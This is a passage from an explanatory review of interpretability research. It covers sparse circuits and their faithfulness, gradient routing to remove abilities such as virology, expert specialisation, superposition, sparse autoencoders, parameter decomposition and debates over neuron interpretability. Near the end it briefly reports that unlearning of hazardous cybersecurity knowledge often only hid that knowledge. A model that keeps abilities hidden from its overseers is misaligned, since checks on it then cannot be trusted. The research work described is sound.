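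The full model made this mistake on long nested lists. Gao and colleagues also made it predict `]]` after a flat list by adding a comment with unmatched opening brackets before the list. These results are strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers derived it from the pruned circuit and it predicted errors in the unpruned model. Dense models of similar ability, in which nearly all weights are non-zero, also failed on long lists.

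### Necessity, sufficiency and the comparison with dense models

The circuits passed tests of sufficiency and necessity. The model still reached the target loss when every node outside a task's circuit was mean-ablated, and it performed the task very badly when only the circuit was ablated. The tests do not measure how removing one task's circuit affects the other 19 tasks, so they do not show that the circuits are separate.

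Gao and colleagues ran the same search on an ordinary dense model trained on code, which predicted Python equally well. Its circuits were about 16 times larger on average at any given loss on the tasks. Even for the simple choice between `]` and `]]`, the smallest circuit the search found was much larger than the task requires.

Part of this gap may arise because the researchers measured circuit size by counting edges. If ten neurons each read from ten channels, a dense circuit has 100 edges, while one with a tenth of the weights has about ten. The search removes whole nodes, not single edges, so the dense count also includes connections that contribute nothing.

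A replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead. It used two-layer models trained on simple stories and tested them on three English tasks. On two of the tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, two of the three sparse models had modestly smaller circuits. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore probably real, but the figure of 16 may overstate it.

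### Limits of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this, but current chips are built to multiply dense tables of numbers, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones. They have not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hope eventually to build a fully understandable model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the approach may not extend to more capable systems.

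The tasks are also very simple. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Writing a working program involves far more than 20 two-way choices, and the circuit for it could be too large for anyone to read.

### Are the circuits faithful?

The replication also raises the more serious problem that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit the full model does not use. One of its tasks was to match a pronoun to a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he", which counts as factual gender under GKnow's classification of names. The smallest circuits had about ten nodes.

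The researcher then replaced the right answers with nonsense, "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. The full model had never learned this rule, so the search must have created the behaviour, as it did in networks with random weights. The nonsense circuit had three times as many nodes as the real one, which suggests that a circuit's size is still some evidence of whether the model learned the behaviour.

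Some parts also worked differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended mainly to the name, but in a pronoun circuit it attended equally to every token. In another circuit, a node that had responded to male names responded to female names instead.

The clearest failure involved sentences with two names, such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The circuits were fitted only to sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. The correct pronoun in these sentences can be found either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have been using something like the first rule. The researcher repeated the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs followed the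 second rule and were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender.

These results do not apply directly to the Python circuits, because the replication used zero-ablation. The researcher chose it because it gave smaller circuits, but suggests that mean-ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for matching pronouns. In a reply to the post, one commenter says mean-ablation usually gave them smaller circuits.

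Gao and colleagues had already defended mean-ablation by arguing that replacing a node with an unnatural value should harm performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for nodes chosen at random, but a search tries many combinations and keeps those that help, so it may find the exceptions. The errors on long lists are better evidence for the bracket circuit because they occurred without any pruning.

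Another reply proposes a stricter test, which would search for a subset of the discarded nodes whose removal makes the circuit fail, rather than removing everything outside the circuit. A circuit that works only because the effects of certain removals cancel out would fail this test. The replication criticises the pruning method but leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful.

### Explaining single weights

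Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search for circuits altogether. They remove one feed-forward weight at a time and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is a number from this list". They test the rule on new text with two measures:

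- Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears if the weight works only where the rule applies.
- Inverse is the share that disappears if it works only where the rule does not apply.

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of that increase, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply leaves 0.009, inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, above the required 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens does not count. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that reliably passed on ten new samples of text.

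| Model | Training data | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | varied text | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same design, so they give the fairest comparison. The sparse one had about six times the dense one's share of explainable weights. But even in the Python model, 85% of the non-zero weights had no short explanation that passed. The study had no dense model trained only on Python.

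### Rewarding clusters of weights

Another approach is to divide the neurons into groups in advance and discourage connections between groups. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measure the separation between groups as:

C = sum of squared weights within groups / sum of all squared weights

If two groups have weights of 3 within each group and 1 between them in each direction, C is (9 + 9)/(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Training minimises the usual error minus λ × C, so moving large weights inside the groups lowers the loss.

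They first measured C in an ordinary image classifier, using an algorithm to find good groups. With two groups, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random groups. Results for Pythia-70m were similar. The weights of ordinary networks are therefore not arranged in nearly separate blocks, although the algorithm may have missed a better division.

The new training produced groups with different functions without anyone assigning them. In an image classifier, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. Another mainly recognised ships but also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds. Circuits for single classes were on average 61% larger in the same kind of network trained without the reward.

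Golechha and colleagues also retrained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text, with its feed-forward weights divided into four groups. Most predictions then needed only one or two groups, while many predictions of a conventionally retrained model needed three or four. The groups shared attention heads and the residual stream, so they were not independent models.

### Sending chosen data to chosen parts

Clusters form without anyone deciding what each should do. *Gradient routing*, by contrast, lets researchers choose in advance where a model learns something. In ordinary training, each example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these changes depending on the example. The model still uses all of its parts to make a prediction, but only the chosen part learns from the result. For an activation a and a mask m, the layer passes on:

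m × a + (1 − m) × fixed(a)

Here "fixed" means the value stays the same but the training signal can't pass back through it. The sum always equals a, so the mask affects only learning.

Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and sent what it learned from predicting the word "California" to a single channel of the residual stream. Afterwards, that channel was also linked to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not sent what the model learned from those words there. They call this absorption. Their explanation is that once a part of the model has learned something useful, the model also uses that part on related text, so there is less need to learn the same thing elsewhere.

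Absorption matters for removing an ability because it is hard to label all the data that teaches it. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to confine what it learned from stories about forests and trees to some extra neurons, which they then deleted. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the neurons removed the ability more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training, but the model performed worse on other stories.

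They also tried to remove knowledge of virology from a model with 700 million weights. They routed 20 words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

| Change in loss | Virology text | General text |
|---|---|---|
| After deleting the neurons | +1.69 | +1.94 |
| After brief retraining on general text, then on two virology examples | +0.18 | +0.03 |

Deleting the neurons damaged general text more than virology, so those neurons were not a separate virology part in the usual sense. The selective effect on virology appeared only after retraining, which repaired nearly all of the damage to general text but less of the damage to virology. This is still useful if the aim is to make an ability hard to recover. Ordinary models often recover quickly. In a 2024 study by Lo and colleagues, cited by Cloud and colleagues, models pruned to remove a concept soon relearned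 it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a later method that should reduce the damage from deletion. On data about the unwanted subject, only the weights reserved for it can change. On other data, the model is trained with those weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. Cloud and colleagues blocked the signal at activations, which could let unwanted knowledge leak into the rest of the network. The later method prevents some of this leakage by blocking changes to the weights directly.

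### Experts that can run alone

Mixture-of-experts models use only a few experts for each token, but the experts often specialise in things like prepositions or punctuation, so a text on any subject uses most of them. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed this by restricting all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts during training. Their model has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. It selects a pool that suits the document as a whole, and the size of the pool varies at random. Documents on similar subjects come to use similar experts, even though nobody labels them by subject.

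Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard model of the same design on a trillion tokens each. The two models performed similarly when they used all their experts. The researchers then kept only the experts that each model used most for a subject, such as physics or history, and tested the model on questions about that subject. With a quarter of the experts, EMO's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, while the standard model's fell by more than 10. With an eighth, accuracy fell by about 3 points for EMO and 15 for the standard model. The choice of experts mattered, because keeping random ones soon reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

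In another test, they trained a standard model and applied the document rule only for the last 50 billion tokens. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions.

| When the document rule applied | All 128 experts | 32 experts | 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 42.8% | 41.4% | 36.1% |
| Last 50 billion tokens only | 42.3% | 38.8% | 32.1% |

A short period of extra training thus gave a standard model much of the separation. The standard model may already have had some hidden organisation by subject, or the extra training may have created it. The result does not show which.

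Wang and colleagues report that some groups of experts specialise in code, but they tested the reduced models on exam subjects and mathematics, not on writing programs. They also tested only whether a group of experts is sufficient for a subject. They suggest that developers could switch off the experts for an unwanted subject, but whether this would remove the ability depends on how much of it the other experts have learned.

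*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) combines experts trained on different domains, including mathematics and code, into one model with five experts. The model performed almost as well using four experts for each token as using all five. With fewer than four, performance fell sharply, most of all in mathematics and code. The combined model therefore seems to need several experts to write code well, even when one has been trained specifically on code.

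### What follows for ordinary models

The special training shows that the tasks do not require the large circuits found in ordinary models. A transformer can predict Python equally well with much smaller circuits, but ordinary training does not favour them. The drawbacks of separation depend on how fine it is. Dividing a model by subject had very little drawback in EMO, while making single connections readable took at least 100 times as much training compute.

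The sparse models don't establish that an ordinary model contains the same circuits in a less tidy form. The shared failure on long lists is suggestive, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark channel in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other kind of mark. The dense model must therefore represent the type of quotation mark in a form that the bridge can change. But they had trained the sparse model to match the dense one, and the result doesn't show that the dense model uses a similarly small circuit.

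The comparisons also do not rule out weaker specialisation in ordinary models. Pruning such models showed that a group of parts can matter more for code than for English without being able to work alone.

For gender, training separate parts would require a way to separate the different things a model learns from the same sentence. "The nurse said she was tired" may be a true statement about a woman, but it also teaches the model how pronouns work and may strengthen the stereotype that nurses are women. Routing the word "she" in that sentence to a chosen part would send everything learned from the word to that part.

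## Whether neurons are the right units to look for

Removing the fifty neurons that link "nurse" with "she" also weakened the link between "sister" and "she". The model may use a single mechanism for both links, in which case nobody can remove one and keep the other at that point in the network. Or it may use two mechanisms that share those neurons, in which case a researcher who divided the network differently could still remove only one link.

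### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose that two neurons together carry two quantities. One, s, is how strongly the text suggests an occupation stereotyped as female. The other, p, is how strongly it suggests a plural noun. The activations are:

neuron 1 = s + p

neuron 2 = s − p

Later layers can recover s as half the sum of the two activations, and p as half the difference. The table gives an example where s is 2 and p is 1.

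| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | s recovered | p recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Subtract s from both | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing either neuron distorts both quantities, but subtracting s from both neurons removes the stereotype and leaves the plural intact. A fixed combination of neurons like this is called a direction, because one can plot the two activations as a point on a plane with one axis per neuron. The directions for s and p are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes. Several directions together form a subspace.

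The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses "superposition" only for a network that represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, though people often use the word for any mixture like the one above. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and superposition is only one possible cause. The neurons in the example above are polysemantic without superposition, since there are two features and two neurons.

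In superposition, two neurons can represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. A feature with a strength of 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network can tell the features apart as long as only one is present. If two are present, both with a strength of 1, each gives a reading of only 0.5.

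With superposition, even removing a direction does some harm. Removing one of these three lowers the reading for each of the other two from 1 to 0.75. The harm should be much smaller in a layer with thousands of neurons, where many directions can be almost at right angles to each other.

### Looking for rotated modules

Saha and colleagues tested whether networks have separate parts that an analysis of single neurons would miss. They take the list of activations h at some layer and multiply it by a table of numbers Q to get a new list, z = Qh. They then divide z into a block for function A, a block for function B and a remainder. What Q may do defines three levels of modularity:

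- **Neurons:** Q only reorders the list, so each block is a set of whole neurons.
- **Rotated subspaces:** Q can also rotate the space, so each block is a set of directions at right angles to the others, like s and p.
- **Linear subspaces:** Q can be any reversible linear map, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space. The directions no longer have to be at right angles.

To remove a block, Saha and colleagues set it to zero and use the inverse of Q to turn the result back into ordinary activations. They score the outcome with a double-dissociation index:

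index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

A negative result counts as 0. Suppose that removing block A lowers accuracy by 0.60 on task A and 0.10 on task B, while removing block B lowers it by 0.50 on task B and 0.05 on task A. The index is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A perfect dissociation would score close to 1.

They applied the index to 256-unit recurrent networks, each trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that share no computation. One requires the network to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other requires it to report the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU whose output is never negative. Others used tanh, which keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

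| Division of the network | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, assigned by their activity on each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated subspaces | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear subspaces | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing subspaces produced a clear, though partial, double dissociation between the two tasks. Removing whole neurons did not, and searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the score only from 0.00 to 0.08. Someone who removed only whole neurons would therefore conclude that the two tasks have no separate parts.

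The choice of activation function affects whether neurons are good units to look for. In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

A more flexible Q gives the search more chances to create a separation that the network does not have, much as a mask can create a behaviour. Saha and colleagues guard against this by running the ablations on new data, and they report control experiments that support their interpretation. The search can also miss the best Q. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear score can't be lower than the best rotated one, yet in the softplus networks the search reached 0.70 with linear maps and 0.73 with rotations. The index also doesn't measure performance on the other nine tasks, which either removal might have damaged.

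### Syntax and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for syntax and meaning in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words and a different meaning. They then trained Q to bring paraphrases close together in one block and sentences with the same structure close together in the other.

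In their abstract they write that syntax and meaning dissociate under ablation. The test they describe for language models is retrieval. Given a sentence, they searched for its nearest neighbours among 71 candidates, for example one paraphrase and 70 sentences with the same structure, and checked whether each block found the right kind. The score is:

score = (success in the right block − success in the wrong block) / success in the right block

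A score of 0 means both blocks do equally well, and 1 means the wrong block never succeeds. In one model, the score for syntax was 0.33 when Q could only reorder units, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a linear map. For meaning, the scores were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66.

So one can read syntax and meaning from different directions, but this is the same kind of evidence as a successful probe. It doesn't show that removing the syntax subspace would make the model lose its grammar but keep its grasp of meaning. Saha and colleagues call a behavioural test of this a natural next step. Their causal evidence comes only from the recurrent networks. The result for meaning is also weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, paraphrases often share words.

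The units in this test were the numbers in a late layer's representation, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, not feed-forward neurons. Poor scores for single units are therefore no evidence that the neurons researchers removed in the gender experiments were the wrong ones to study.

Researchers could use the same method to look for separate directions for stereotypical and factual gender, using pairs of prompts that differ in only one of the two. They would also need an ablation test, because retrieval could succeed just by distinguishing words for occupations from words for relatives. If "nurse" and "sister" both activate the same direction for "female person", no rotation will separate stereotypical from factual gender at that layer.

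### Sparse autoencoders

Saha and colleagues must choose two functions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that looks for directions without being told what they should mean. It takes the activations x of one layer, turns them into a longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(Ax + b)

rebuilt x = Df + c

Training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise the squared difference between x and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty on the total size of f. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and removing a feature means subtracting its direction from x in proportion to its activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues for this approach on the grounds that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

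In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced SHIFT, the best-known use of these features against gender bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and it learned to rely heavily on gender. They then found the features that most influenced its answers, read text that activated each one, and removed those that seemed to concern gender rather than profession. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier then relied much less on gender and identified more professions correctly. Removing neurons instead of features worked less well.

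SHIFT is good evidence that gender and profession are separable, but its goal was easier than removing a stereotype from a language model. Classifying professions doesn't require any information about gender, so the person choosing which features to discard can include those for "she" or for women's names without making the classifier worse. Discarding the same features from a language model would make it worse at predicting "she" after "sister".

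People usually describe features, like neurons, by the text that activates them, which can hide differences in what the features do. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, report that features with similar descriptions often have different effects. In one case, a question about the colour of grass activated several features for "green". Two of them had similar examples and promoted similar words, but affected the model differently. Choosing "gender features" by their descriptions could likewise group together features that have different effects.

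Another difficulty is feature splitting, in which one broad feature can break up into several narrow ones when researchers make the list of features longer. Whether a model has one gender feature or twenty may depend on the length of the list, just as the number of programming modules in Qwen2.5-3B depended on K.

Even a perfect list of features would leave the connections between them hard to interpret. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features write to and read from a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two unrelated features can therefore seem strongly connected through the weights even if they never occur together in real text. Someone tracing how "nurse" leads to "she" would have to distinguish these accidental connections from the ones the model relies on.

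### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece, called a subcomponent, measures how far its input points along one direction, V, and adds that amount of another direction, U, to the output. A neuron's column of output weights is a special case in which V selects a single neuron. There can be more subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate functions that are in superposition.

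Many different sets of subcomponents would add up to W. To choose among them, Bushnaq and colleagues train a separate network to give every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and one with g = 1 must stay. Training makes g as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals under many different removals. Some of these removals are random, and others are chosen by a search to disrupt the predictions as much as possible.

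The search for damaging removals can detect subcomponents whose effects cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing either one alone changes the score by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged, so a test that switches off all the supposedly unimportant parts together would miss them. The method counts both as important because it requires that unimportant subcomponents be removable in any combination. This resembles the stricter test that one commenter proposed for circuits in sparse models.

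The researchers divided the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and each token required 205 on average. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
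|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss increased from 2.71 to 3.02, a level the original model had already reached after 8% of its training, so the 205 subcomponents are an incomplete account of what the model does on a token. The protection against harmful removals is also limited. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

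One of their subcomponents shows especially clearly that a subcomponent can be active without affecting the output. It forms part of the query in an attention layer and responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems". Yet it usually affects the output only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before the verb, as in "there is". It is just as active in phrases like "she is", but usually has no effect there because no key matches the query. A recording of its activity would suggest that it matters in both cases.

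The results also cast doubt on attention heads as units. One pair of subcomponents makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens. When the researchers removed the query half of the pair, this attention fell sharply. Removing a single head would disrupt only part of this behaviour, along with whatever else that head does.

Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, the subcomponents did not split when the researchers allowed more of them. The number in use stayed about the same with up to four times the capacity. This makes the method better, at least in principle, for counting the parts of a gender mechanism. It would be useful to find a subcomponent that maps "nurse" to "female", separate from the one that does this for "sister". Researchers could then remove it without changing the neurons that turn "female" into "she". However, the model they studied has only 67 million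 parameters and is far from able to write working programs.

### The case for neurons

All of these methods are based on the assumption that neurons mix too many functions to be studied directly, which several researchers challenged in late 2026. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In SwiGLU models, a neuron with a negative activation adds the opposite of its usual output, so its two poles can have different functions.

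This is a large change from 2023, when, as Cammarata recalls, an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The essay attributes the difference to better tools and newer model designs. It also reinterprets some of the classic evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, a well-known neuron that responded to both cats and cars in an early image model was detecting a V shape common to both.

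Cammarata explains many other mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by responding to one input and comes to respond to related ones during training. The inputs can look unrelated to someone who doesn't know this history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure is weak because "one job" can be defined so loosely. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as the same job because one grew out of the other, few neurons will fail the test. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on how weak activations are treated and on what counts as one thing, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment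 Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is understood by anyone.

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides a more controlled test. It looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

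Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent something related to the fact. Individual neurons can therefore have clear meanings even when no small group of them controls a given fact.

### How many neurons a model needs

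Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the same view in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which neurons caused them and which used the result. Most neurons had either a single role or one that far outweighed the rest. This is a better definition of a role than the similarity of the texts that activate the neuron, because it depends on what the network does with the neuron's output.

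The small share of neurons needed on each token may not help in finding small sub-networks, because the number of neurons can still be large. The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three dense families.

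The reply raises two further problems with the 92.2% figure. First, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. When its neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. Second, the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends similar tokens to the same expert. In two other models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

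None of these figures shows how many of the neurons have one job. inneratom-ai plan a separate study of the 90% claim.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with feed-forward neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. According to a summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata's essay reports that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. If so, training a sparse autoencoder to look for gender features may add little to a careful study of the neurons.

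Saha and colleagues found that single units in a language model's late-layer representations were poor units of analysis, but Cammarata, Tigges and Shone and their co-authors studied feed-forward neurons, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A feed-forward neuron has its own non-linear function, which makes it more likely to work as a unit. The softplus networks, whose activation function resembles ReLU, also had fairly specialised units. Turner and colleagues do disagree, because they still describe each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on the context.

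### What clear neurons would mean for gender and code

A neuron can have a single clear function and still be the wrong one to remove. The Olmo neuron that separates "spokesman" from "she" seems to be an example. Cammarata's view would count it as clean, meaning that it has one function, but removing it would weaken facts along with stereotypes. If most neurons are clean, the failure to remove stereotypes neatly is more likely to come from one mechanism used for both facts and stereotypes than from two mechanisms that share neurons. Looking for units other than neurons would then help less.

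It would be better to search earlier in the network, for neurons that are active on particular occupations and add something like "female". This requires selecting neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used both criteria to choose neurons for controlling a model's behaviour, and the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A fair test on gender would select neurons for occupations in the same way and then measure their effect on words like "sister".

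Model size may also matter. Cammarata trained image models of different sizes and found that a small one might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific kinds of car. A language model larger than those in the GKnow experiments might similarly have separate neurons for gendered occupations and for female relatives, but this is a guess based on image models.

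The counts from inneratom-ai suggest that the sub-network that writes a program will be large, even if every neuron has a clear function. Writing one token of text used more than a fifth of the neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model, and a whole program requires many different tokens. Researchers might be able to list these neurons and describe what each does, but many, such as those that match brackets, would probably also be used for mathematics or ordinary punctuation. In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron might also look specific to code only because the router sends little else to its expert.

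Interpretable neurons could still make it easier to check whether an edit has worked. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining individual neurons helped show how. The same inspection could show whether a model that no longer writes Python has lost the ability or has only stopped using it.
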